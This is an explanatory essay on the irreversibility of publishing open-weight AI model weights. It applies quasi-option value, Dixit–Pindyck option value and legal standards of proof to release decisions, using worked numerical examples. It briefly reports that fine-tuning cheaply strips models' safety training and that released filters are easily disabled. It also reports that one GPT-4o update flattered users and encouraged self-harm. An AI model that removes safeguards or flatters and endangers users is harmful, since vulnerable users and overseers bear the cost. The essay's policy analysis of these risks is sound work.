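# Irreversibility, option value and the standard of proof for releasing AI models that cannot be recalled

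## Why can a published model not be recalled, and how final is that?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy. If the developer later finds a fault, it can warn people, but they may ignore the warning. Most commercial chatbots are hosted models, whose weights stay on servers that the provider controls, so the provider can correct a fault or take the model offline.

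People disagree about what should follow from that difference. Publication has large benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny, cheaper research, private use on an organisation's own machines, and versions for languages that commercial developers neglect. The worry is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and set off a debate over whether the United States should ban such models, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, asking how much extra caution an irreversible decision calls for. Their answers depend on what exactly is permanent and on what the decision-maker could learn by waiting.

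### Weights and access

A language model turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Training sets these numbers, and they hold what the model has learned, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publishing them lets other people reuse and adapt the model. The weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

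The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people use it through an app or through a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests. Some companies also let customers adjust a model through such an interface without handing it over. After that come downloadable weights, and the most open level is weights, training data and code together, without restrictions. Whether a model can be recalled depends on whether outsiders hold its weights or can only send it requests. Licence terms do little to change this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 to show that limits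 on who may have the weights are hard to enforce.

Moonshot had complete control over access to Kimi K3 for eleven days. It launched the model as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and released the full weights on July 27, as its *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement had promised. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It could have restricted access in the same way for a safety problem. After the weights were released, it could do so only on its own service.

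### What the provider gives up

A provider can control a hosted model because every request and answer passes through the provider's machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), this lets the provider monitor and rate-limit use, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The provider loses these controls over each downloaded copy of a published model, because requests to that copy no longer pass through its machines.

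Monitoring fails because a copy on someone's own computer sends no usage data to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues note a partial exception, which is that some people run open models on dedicated hosting platforms. These platforms know what they are running, and a developer may persuade them to watch for abuse, but anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model elsewhere. Rate limits and bans also fail, because they apply to accounts and a person who has the model file doesn't need one. Only hardware limits how much that person can use the model.

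Publication weakens both the safeguards around a model and those trained into it. A developer can publish the filters that screen requests and answers along with the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), users can trivially switch them off. Models are also trained to refuse some requests. A provider that hosts its model can improve this training and give every customer the new version overnight, but people who hold published weights can keep the old version, and anyone who wants to exploit its flaws has good reason to do so.

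On July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot could still have tightened the safeguards for every user that week, but once the weights were published, any tightening would reach only the people who chose to adopt it.

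Shutdown is the last means of control, and Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the file-sharing site Hugging Face. Governments face the same problem. Just Security, a law and policy outlet, argues that a rush to ban models like Kimi K3 would fail because nobody can recall weights that are already on private servers.

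For these reasons, a developer that starts with hosted access can either keep the model closed or publish it later, but one that starts by publishing it cannot close it again. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject.

### Why later harm is hard to foresee

Losing these controls matters more because tests before release cannot establish everything the weights could ever do. The versions in circulation a year later may differ a good deal from the one the developer tested.

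People can change a published model by removing its safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can undo the model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Closed models are also vulnerable if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, but the provider can detect the attempt and cut off the customer. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they expect that defences will at best make tampering laborious. Tse and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

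A published model can also be improved. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in ability increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including refining it for particular tasks and letting it compute for longer before it answers. The French company Mistral provided an example in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores. Mistral did that training itself before publishing the weights, but once weights are public, anyone with enough chips can continue the training, and people with far fewer can connect the model to tools or embed it in software that acts on its own.

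A judgement at release that a model is safe applies only to that version on that date. The uncertainty about what happens later includes possible benefits, since outsiders may also find flaws, build defences and put the model to uses its developer never considered.

### How final is final?

"Nobody can recall it" is strictly true of the files. It is less true of what people can do with them.

Hardware is the most obvious limit on who can use a published model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, according to Northflank, a cloud company that sells hosting for the model. Moonshot has published no minimum. Dugan (2026) explains in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that the machine must store all 2.8 trillion of the model's parameters, even though the model uses only about 104 billion at a time. Tse and colleagues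 conclude that for the largest models the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for now, but people can rent chips, and others can compress the weights to run on cheaper machines. Hardware may also get cheaper, which would let more people run the same weights.

Hosting sites can take a model down, which helps a little. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Removal presumably does the most good in the first hours, before many people have the file, but that is also when anyone is least likely to have discovered a reason for it.

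Published models also become obsolete. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on June 16, 2026. A month later Kimi K3 had passed it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months and finds that it resets with every release cycle. Most users therefore move on quickly. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, and GLM-5.2 is still as capable of attacking networks as it was at release. Newer models reduce its marginal risk, which is the difference that its continued existence makes.

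Releasing a hosted model is less reversible than it looks. Thieves could steal the model's weights and publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Withdrawing a hosted model also stops only further harm. When OpenAI returned to the older GPT-4o, it did not undo whatever users had already done with the faulty version's encouragement.

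### Three claims inside one word

People who call a release "irreversible" may mean that nobody can withdraw the model, that nobody can repair the harm, or that the harm would be very bad. These claims are independent, as a few invented cases show.

| Case | Can anyone withdraw the model? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Is the harm severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model garbles place names | No | Yes, by correcting the text | No |
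| A hosted model miscalculates customers' invoices | Yes | Yes, by refunds | No |
| A hosted model helps an intruder publish a hospital's patient records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modified copies of an open-weight model help many intruders do the same | No | No | Yes |

Stolen hospital records stay leaked whether the thief used a hosted model or a published one, so the permanence and gravity of the harm are reasons for care with both. Only publication removes the ability to recall the model. A provider that learns of an attack on one hospital can act before the next attack, whereas a publisher cannot. An argument for treating open weights more strictly has to rest on that lost chance to respond, and it is weak where the response would have come too late anyway.

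### Safety cases, standards and burdens

Any stricter treatment needs a way to specify how strict it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adopts the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A simple one might argue that a model available to anyone with an account could cause a catastrophe only if it had certain abilities, and then present tests in which it did not show them.

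Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows a margin for later improvement, including a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and calls for a new safety case once the model has used up that margin. This is sensible for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw if the new case fails, but close to useless for published weights, which would remain in circulation. The original safety case for published weights therefore has to hold for as long as the copies matter.

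The standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be that release is safe before allowing it. If the evidence leaves a 5% chance that a model is harmful, a board that requires 90% confidence in safety will approve the release, and a board that requires 99% will refuse it. The definition of "safe" is a separate matter. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if a model has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Two regulators could agree on that limit and still differ over how sure they must be that a model stays under it.

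The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence and who loses if that evidence is inconclusive. A safety case puts the burden on the developer because it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Some companies have accepted a version of this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though no test had shown that they would. If the burden had been on those who objected to release, the same results would have allowed the companies to release the models without the added safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous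 but cannot show it to be safe. If Krueger is right, such cases may be common, and the burden of proof will often decide the outcome by itself.

Irreversibility might justify a higher standard of proof, so that a board willing to host a model at 90% confidence would require more before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues lean this way. Their framework, which Z.ai helped write even though it publishes open weights itself, sets more cautious capability limits for open models because no later control will make up for an error. Irreversibility might instead justify keeping the same standard but waiting longer, in the expectation that some of the missing evidence will emerge. Or it might justify a staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access and publishes the weights last, if at all. Waiting gains little for a developer who already has strong evidence. A higher standard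 may amount to a permanent refusal if no available test can settle the matter.

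## What is quasi-option value, and how does it change a release decision?

A developer that holds a model back for six months can use what it learns in that time to decide whether to publish the weights. If it publishes them now, it may still learn the same things, but too late to inform that decision. Quasi-option value is the value of being able to use that information. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about forests and other wild land, and it leads to an exact rule for when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks.

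### From wild land to published weights

Analysts ordinarily judge a project by its expected net present value. They weight its benefits and costs by probability, discount those that come later, and approve the project if the total beats never doing it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower a project's net benefits and justify restricting it. Its main example, recounted in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but once they log it they can't get the old forest back. Arrow and Fisher therefore argued that the expected benefits of logging need an adjustment for "the loss of options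 it entails". Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Fisher, quoted by Sunstein, later reduced the argument to three conditions: the decision-maker is uncertain about future costs and benefits, time is likely to reduce that uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. When all three hold, the reversible alternative has an extra value that ordinary analysis leaves out. Publishing a model's weights can meet these conditions. The developer doesn't know how much harm the model will enable, may learn more from further testing, and can't take the weights back.

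Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, quantify the idea with a partly hypothetical example. A wild perennial relative of corn grows in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a cheaper perennial crop, but developing the land would destroy the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assume only a 25% chance that preservation brings any benefit, and they put the expected future benefit of development at $3.1 billion and that of preservation at under $0.8 billion. They still calculate an option value of $328 million, because research might show that the plant is worth more than the development. The authorities should therefore delay development unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

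In this example, people learn about the plant by studying it, and Fisher and Hanemann assume that developing the land would not affect how fast they learn. That assumption is reasonable for a wild grass but less so for an AI model, because publishing the model lets many more people study it.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) examined how quasi-option value relates to the value of information in general. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) explains his reasoning. Information is valuable to a decision-maker if it could change a decision. A discovery about the plant could change what the authorities do while the land is wild, but after development it changes nothing, so it has no value to them. Quasi-option value is the value of later information if nobody has yet taken the irreversible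 step.

The zero is a simplification for AI, because a developer that gets bad news about a published model can still warn people.

### When to act now

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, fits the value of waiting and the value of acting into one calculation with two periods. In the first period a decision-maker either takes an irreversible step or holds off. The truth about the consequences then emerges. In the second period a decision-maker who held off can still act, while one who acted is stuck with the result. Traeger had ecosystems and investments in mind. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, the calculation needs four present values, each an average over what might turn out to be true:

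- V(now): the developer publishes in the first period.
- V(never): the developer never publishes.
- V(later): the developer holds off, but must settle today, on today's information, whether to publish in the second period.
- V(learn): the developer holds off, finds out the truth and then decides.

Publishing now needs only one value, because the developer has no decision left to make afterwards, however much it learns. The differences between the four give the quantities that matter:

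- Expected net present value = V(now) − V(never)
- Simple option value = V(later) − V(never)
- Quasi-option value = V(learn) − V(later)

A developer that can wait and learn should publish now only if V(now) is greater than V(learn). The ordinary rule, which is to publish whenever net present value is positive, would be right if the choice were now or never.

To turn this into a rule about option values, subtract V(never) from both sides. On the left, V(now) − V(never) is the net present value. On the right is V(learn) − V(never), the whole gain from being able to wait, learn and then choose. Going from V(never) up to V(later) adds the simple option value, and going from V(later) up to V(learn) adds the quasi-option value. So the developer should publish now only if:

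net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

A developer that holds a model back can still release it later and collect much of the value then. This gives waiting a simple option value, which is easy to forget. Traeger gives an example in which a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. If a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff today, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the simple option value is 0.9. It is better to wait, because the two option values add up to 1.35, which is more than the net present value. Someone who compared the net present value with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly go ahead. Acting at once would be better only if next period's payoffs counted for less than two-thirds of today's.

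### The rule applied to a release

Suppose there are two periods and a model is harmful with probability p = 0.08. Once published, it yields a benefit B = 1 in each period if it is benign and does harm H = 9 in each period if it is not. The discount factor δ = 0.9 converts next period's amounts into today's. The developer learns between the periods whether the model is harmful. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

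In a single period, a published model has an expected payoff of

(0.92 × 1) − (0.08 × 9) = 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20

Publishing now brings this payoff in both periods, so V(now) = 0.20 + (0.9 × 0.20) = 0.38. Never publishing brings nothing, so V(never) is 0 and the net present value is also 0.38. A developer using the ordinary rule would publish.

If the developer commits today to publishing next period, it gets one discounted payoff, so V(later) is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. If it waits to learn whether the model is benign, it publishes only if it is, which has a 92% chance, so V(learn) is 0.9 × 0.92 × 1 = 0.828. The table shows the payoff of each plan in each case, with second-period amounts discounted.

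| Plan | If the model is benign (92%) | If it is harmful (8%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | +1.9 | −17.1 | 0.38 |
| Commit now to publishing next period | +0.9 | −8.1 | 0.18 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +0.9 | 0 | 0.828 |

The simple option value is 0.18 − 0 = 0.18, and the quasi-option value is 0.828 − 0.18 = 0.648. Their sum, 0.828, exceeds the net present value of 0.38, so the developer should wait, even though the model is 92% likely to be benign and publishing it now is better than never publishing it.

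The quasi-option value comes entirely from the harmful case. If the model is benign, the developer gets 0.9 whether it commits in advance or waits to learn the truth. If the model is harmful, committing in advance leads to a loss of 8.1, which the developer can avoid by learning the truth first. An 8% chance of avoiding that loss is worth 0.648, or δpH in symbols. The quasi-option value excludes the first period's expected harm of 0.72, because the developer avoids that harm by holding off, whether or not it learns anything.

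A developer who waits gives up the first period's expected payoff of 0.20, which is 0.92 of benefit less 0.72 of harm. Waiting is still the better choice, because its gain of 0.648 exceeds this loss by 0.448.

Real tests would not reveal the whole truth, so 0.648 is the most that information could be worth here. If the developer's tests caught only half of harmful models and never raised a false alarm, the quasi-option value would fall by half, to 0.324, which is still more than the loss from delay.

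The answer changes if the developer can recall the model. Suppose it offers the model as a hosted service, with the same benefits and harms per period, and shuts the service down after one period if the model proves harmful. It gets 0.20 in the first period and 0.828 in the second, for a total of 1.028. That is better than waiting, so it should launch at once. Publishing the weights now is worth 0.38, which is 0.648 less than hosting. This difference equals the quasi-option value, so in this example quasi-option value is also what the developer loses by giving up recall. A developer would have to weigh that loss against the benefits of publication that hosting can't match.

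### Why the argument needs no risk aversion

A risk-averse person would rather have 1 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 2. The developer in the example has no such preference. It considers an 8% chance of losing 9 exactly as bad as a certain loss of 0.72, and it waits only because waiting has a higher expected value. Fisher and Hanemann stress that their results don't depend on risk aversion either.

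The proof compares the best average payoff the developer can get with and without information. Without information, it must choose one action for both cases. Publishing averages 0.20 per period and holding back yields 0, so its best average payoff is 0.20. With information, it can publish if the model is benign, for a payoff of 1, and hold back if it is harmful, for a payoff of 0, which averages 0.92. Information can never lower the best average payoff, because the developer could always ignore it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The gap here is 0.72, or 0.648 after discounting, which is the same quasi-option value as before.

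Confusion arises partly because economists had already used the term "option value" for something else. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, traces the older concept to work by Cicchetti and Freeman in 1971. That concept depends on risk aversion, involves no learning over time, and can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their own idea from it.

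In the example, even a developer with no aversion to risk would wait, so critics in the debate over open weights can't dismiss the argument for waiting as timidity. To change the developer's mind, they would have to show that the harm is less likely or less serious than the developer thinks, that delay has greater downsides, or that it would learn too little by waiting.

### A second option value and a double-counting trap

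Economists who study business investment developed a related idea. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the observation that a firm usually can't recover the money it invests, but can often delay investing while it learns more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, Pindyck and Avinash Dixit compared the opportunity to make such an investment to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. A firm uses up its option when it invests, so it can no longer wait to learn more before deciding.

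Dixit and Pindyck illustrated the value of waiting with a factory that makes one widget per period forever, and *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks the figures. The factory costs 1,600. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next period on the price will be either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of 600. Waiting one period, and then building only if the price rises, is worth 773. Economists now call the difference of 173 the Dixit–Pindyck option value.

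The Dixit–Pindyck value is the best a decision-maker can do with the chance to wait and learn, minus the best it can do when the choice is now or never. For the model release, it is 0.828 − 0.38 = 0.448. Traeger shows that this value requires a different decision rule from quasi-option value. The decision-maker should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive and use the ordinary net present value rule if it is zero.

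The Dixit–Pindyck value already has the value of acting now subtracted from it, so a decision-maker shouldn't compare it with net present value. If the factory's owner made that comparison, they would see that 600 is more than 173, build at once and lose the 173. The next table shows how a developer could make the same mistake. It keeps the values of B, H and δ from the release example and changes only the probability of harm.

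| Probability of harm | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0 | Publish now |
| 7% | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.567 | 0.267 | Wait |
| 8% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.448 | Wait |
| 12% | −0.38 | 0 | 0.792 | 0.792 | Wait |

At 8% the mistake doesn't change the decision, because 0.448 happens to be more than 0.38. At 7% a developer that compared 0.267 with 0.57 would publish when it should wait. It would also publish wrongly at 7% if it left out the simple option value, because the quasi-option value alone is just below the net present value.

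At a 12% probability of harm, the two option values are the same. A developer with no prospect of learning would never publish such a model, because the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. Information is useful here because it might clear the model for release, so the quasi-option value is the expected benefit of releasing it later, δ(1 − p)B, instead of δpH. With these numbers, the formula changes at a 10% probability of harm, where the expected harm and benefit of publishing are equal. Information is worth most at that point, where the quasi-option value peaks at 0.81.

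Specialists have also confused the two values. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate replied in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that his proof was flawed. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the value of new information, which is the quasi-option value, and the value of postponement by itself. In the 8% example, these two parts are 0.648 and −0.20, which again add up to 0.448. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt partly defended Fisher by showing that the Dixit–Pindyck and quasi-option values coincide in some cases where the decision-maker would have held off anyway, as in the 12% example.

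The confusion also appears in official guidance. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of information gained by delay. But its formula gives the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the value of waiting minus the larger of the values of immediate development and permanent preservation. A safety board that took a figure from one source and a decision rule from another could easily make the wrong decision.

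The 2015 finance paper finds little practical use for quasi-option value. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably simpler as a decision rule, but thinks that quasi-option value and simple option value together explain more about the trade-off. His breakdown seems better for model releases. It distinguishes between what a developer could gain from further evidence and what it keeps just by being able to publish later. This is useful because people who disagree about a release often disagree about how much the evidence would tell them.

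### How much the correction matters in practice

The OECD warns against listing quasi-option value as one more benefit of preservation, alongside recreation or wildlife. It comes from making the decision better and doesn't make the forest itself more valuable. Similarly, a developer shouldn't add 0.648 to its estimate of the harm a model might do, because the calculation already includes that harm, and 0.648 is the part that better timing could avoid.

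Economists have made few estimates of quasi-option value in real decisions, and the results vary. OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation. But it mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, Corrigan and colleagues found that the cost of committing now was more than 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvements. The survey had only 158 respondents and measured a related quantity in a different way, so the two results are hard to compare.

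The Costa Rican finding is a caution for anyone applying the theory to AI. In the example, the ordinary rule and the full rule give different answers when the probability of harm is 8%. At 5%, the developer should publish now under both rules, since publishing is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth 0.855. Two boards could accept every step of the theory and still reach opposite decisions because one put the probability at 5% and the other at 8%.

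## How much more confidence does irreversibility demand?

In the release example, releasing now is better than waiting at a 5% probability of harm, but worse at 7%. The release threshold, p*, lies between the two. It is the highest probability that a model is harmful at which releasing it now is still better than waiting. This threshold works as a standard of proof, because a developer with a threshold of 10% has to be at least 90% confident that its model is benign. Legal scholars worked out how to set such thresholds long ago.

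### Two errors and their costs

In 1968 John Kaplan argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that a jury should compare the costs of its possible mistakes. It can convict an innocent person, at a cost Di, or acquit a guilty one, at a cost Dg. If the probability of guilt is P, convicting has an expected cost of (1 − P)Di and acquitting has an expected cost of PDg. The jury should convict only if acquitting would cost more, which is true when

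P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di)

Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) shows that a jury that considers it ten times worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty needs a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%, to convict. If both mistakes are equally bad, anything over one half is enough. Kaplan thought the required probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* notes on his article.

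Ligertwood disliked that flexibility because, during a spate of burglaries, a jury might think it so harmful to free the real burglar that it would convict a man with a bad record on slight evidence. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objected more broadly that mathematical methods conflict with other values that matter in a trial. These are good reasons for caution about punishing people, but they are weaker objections when a board is deciding whether to release an AI model.

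*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) explains why the standard of proof should depend on the purpose of the decision. A court that punishes past acts also influences how people behave beforehand, so the best standard depends on how much wrongdoing it deters and how much innocent activity it discourages. A licensing authority only decides whether something may go ahead. Kaplow compares this to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of treatment by how likely the patient is to have the disease. A driving examiner should therefore demand a different degree of certainty about someone who will transport hazardous substances than about an ordinary motorist. Deciding whether to publish a model's weights is much more like deciding whether to grant a licence than like judging a past act.

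Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, applied the error-cost approach to chemicals. Page imagines an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. It gives 10 million women relief worth $30 each, or $300 million in total. If it causes birth defects, 1,000 victims will each suffer $1 million of damage, or $1 billion in total. Withdrawing a safe drug by mistake would lose the $300 million. Leaving a harmful one on sale would cost a net $700 million, because the women would still get their relief. Withdrawal is therefore the better choice when the probability of birth defects exceeds 300/(300 + 700), or 30%. A court that put the probability at 45% should rule against the drug, even though it is probably safe, because the ruling will influence which drugs manufacturers sell in future.

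Safety engineering applies the same principle. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case should require more confidence the more harm the system could do. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

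### Three thresholds for one model

The release example uses a benefit of B = 1, a harm of H = 9 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Suppose first that the developer hosts the model and can shut it down after one period if it proves harmful. Launching now adds an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH in that period. Later periods don't affect the choice, because the developer will know the truth by then and will run the model only if it is benign. It should launch now if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, so

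p* = B/(B + H) = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%

If the developer publishes the weights and the model matters for two periods, publishing now is worth (1 + δ)[(1 − p)B − pH]. Waiting, learning the truth and publishing only a benign model is worth δ(1 − p)B. Publishing now is better if (1 − p)B is greater than p(1 + δ)H, so

p* = B/(B + (1 + δ)H) = 1/(1 + 17.1) = 5.5%

This formula counts two periods of harm but only one of benefit because a developer that waits avoids both periods of harm if the model is harmful, and loses only the first period's benefit if it is benign.

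If copies of a harmful model go on doing the same harm indefinitely, the discounted total is H(1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to H/(1 − δ), or 90. One period of waiting still reveals the truth and still costs one period's benefit, so

p* = B/(B + H/(1 − δ)) = 1/(1 + 90) = 1.1%

| Model | Release threshold | Confidence required | Odds required that the model is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with recall after one period | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
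| Published, with harm lasting two periods | 5.5% | 94.5% | 17.1 to 1 |
| Published, with harm lasting indefinitely | 1.1% | 98.9% | 90 to 1 |

Raising the required confidence from 90% to 98.9% cuts the permitted risk to about a ninth. Odds make this clearer and also show how much new evidence a developer would need. Kaplow (2024) argues that likelihood ratios can clarify many legal standards. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A developer that is 92% confident that its model is benign has odds of 11.5 to 1, which is enough for hosting. To reach 98.9%, or 90 to 1, it would need test results that are about eight times as likely to come from a benign model as from a harmful one. This calculation doesn't establish whether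 tests before release can provide evidence that strong.

The 1.1% threshold is an extreme case because it assumes that the harm never fades, although newer models make old ones matter less. If the harm from a published model halved each period, the threshold would be 5.8%, close to the two-period figure. If the harm did last indefinitely, raising the discount factor to 0.95 would lower the threshold to 0.55%. All these figures assume that waiting one period resolves all the uncertainty, and the thresholds are higher if it resolves less.

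A board that is unsure of the probability itself can also misapply a low threshold. Suppose its advisers think there is an 80% chance that p is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The board could reason that p is probably below the 1.1% threshold and approve publication. But the weighted average of these estimates is 1.4%, which is above the threshold. Page showed that expected costs depend on this average, and that asking whether the probability is "more likely than not" below the threshold tends to be too lenient when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit.

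### How much of the bar comes from severity?

Irreversibility accounts for only 8.9 percentage points of the 98.9% requirement. If a mistaken release did as much harm as a correct one did good, a developer would need just over 50% confidence to host a model. In the example, the harm is nine times the benefit, which raises the requirement to 90% even while the developer can still recall the model. The next table varies the harm and keeps B = 1 and δ = 0.9.

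| Harm per period | Confidence to host | Confidence to publish, two periods | Confidence to publish, indefinite harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Severity sets the odds required for hosting, which are H to B. In the example, losing the ability to recall the model multiplies those odds by 1.9 over two periods and by 10 if the harm lasts indefinitely. In the indefinite case, release therefore requires the same odds as hosting a model ten times as harmful.

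This is a problem for anyone who wants strict rules for open weights and light ones for hosted models. A hosted model with a harm of 99 requires slightly more confidence than a published model with a harm of 9, even if the published model's harm never ends. Evidence that a model could help someone cause a disaster raises the estimate of H, and therefore the confidence required for both kinds of release. Irreparable damage, such as a leak of patients' records, also raises H, because all its lasting consequences count as harm in the period when it happens. Only the multiplier of 1.9 or 10 is specific to publication.

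### A hurdle for uncertainty that never ends

In the example, all the uncertainty disappears after one period. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) dropped that assumption. In their problem, a firm can pay an unrecoverable cost I at any time to obtain a project worth V, and V keeps changing at random. The firm can always see what the project is worth today, but never what it will be worth tomorrow. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* simplifies the problem by fixing the cost and shows that the firm should invest only when the project's value reaches

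V* = I × β/(β − 1)

The multiple β/(β − 1) is the Dixit–Pindyck hurdle. Three quantities determine β. The first is the interest rate, r. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the project's value varies from year to year. The payout rate, y, is the yearly income that the firm gives up by not owning the project yet, as a share of the project's value. The formula is

β = 1/2 − (r − y)/σ² + √{[(r − y)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

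With an interest rate and a payout rate of 4% each and a volatility of 20%, r − y is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. So β = 0.5 + √2.25 = 2, and the hurdle is 2/(2 − 1) = 2. The firm should invest only once the project is worth at least twice its cost.

To see why, suppose the project is worth exactly its cost of 1 today, and the firm plans to invest once the value rises to some trigger T. Its profit will then be T − 1, but the value may reach T late or never. When β is 2, a dollar received when the value first reaches T is worth 1/T² today, so the plan is worth (T − 1)/T². That comes to 0.222 for a trigger of 1.5, 0.25 for 2, and 0.222 for 3. The best trigger is 2, because a lower one yields too little profit and a higher one makes the firm wait too long.

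The hurdle rises with uncertainty, to about 2.8 at a volatility of 30%. It falls as the cost of waiting rises, to about 1.4 if the payout rate doubles to 8% and volatility stays at 20%. As in the release example, these results don't depend on risk aversion.

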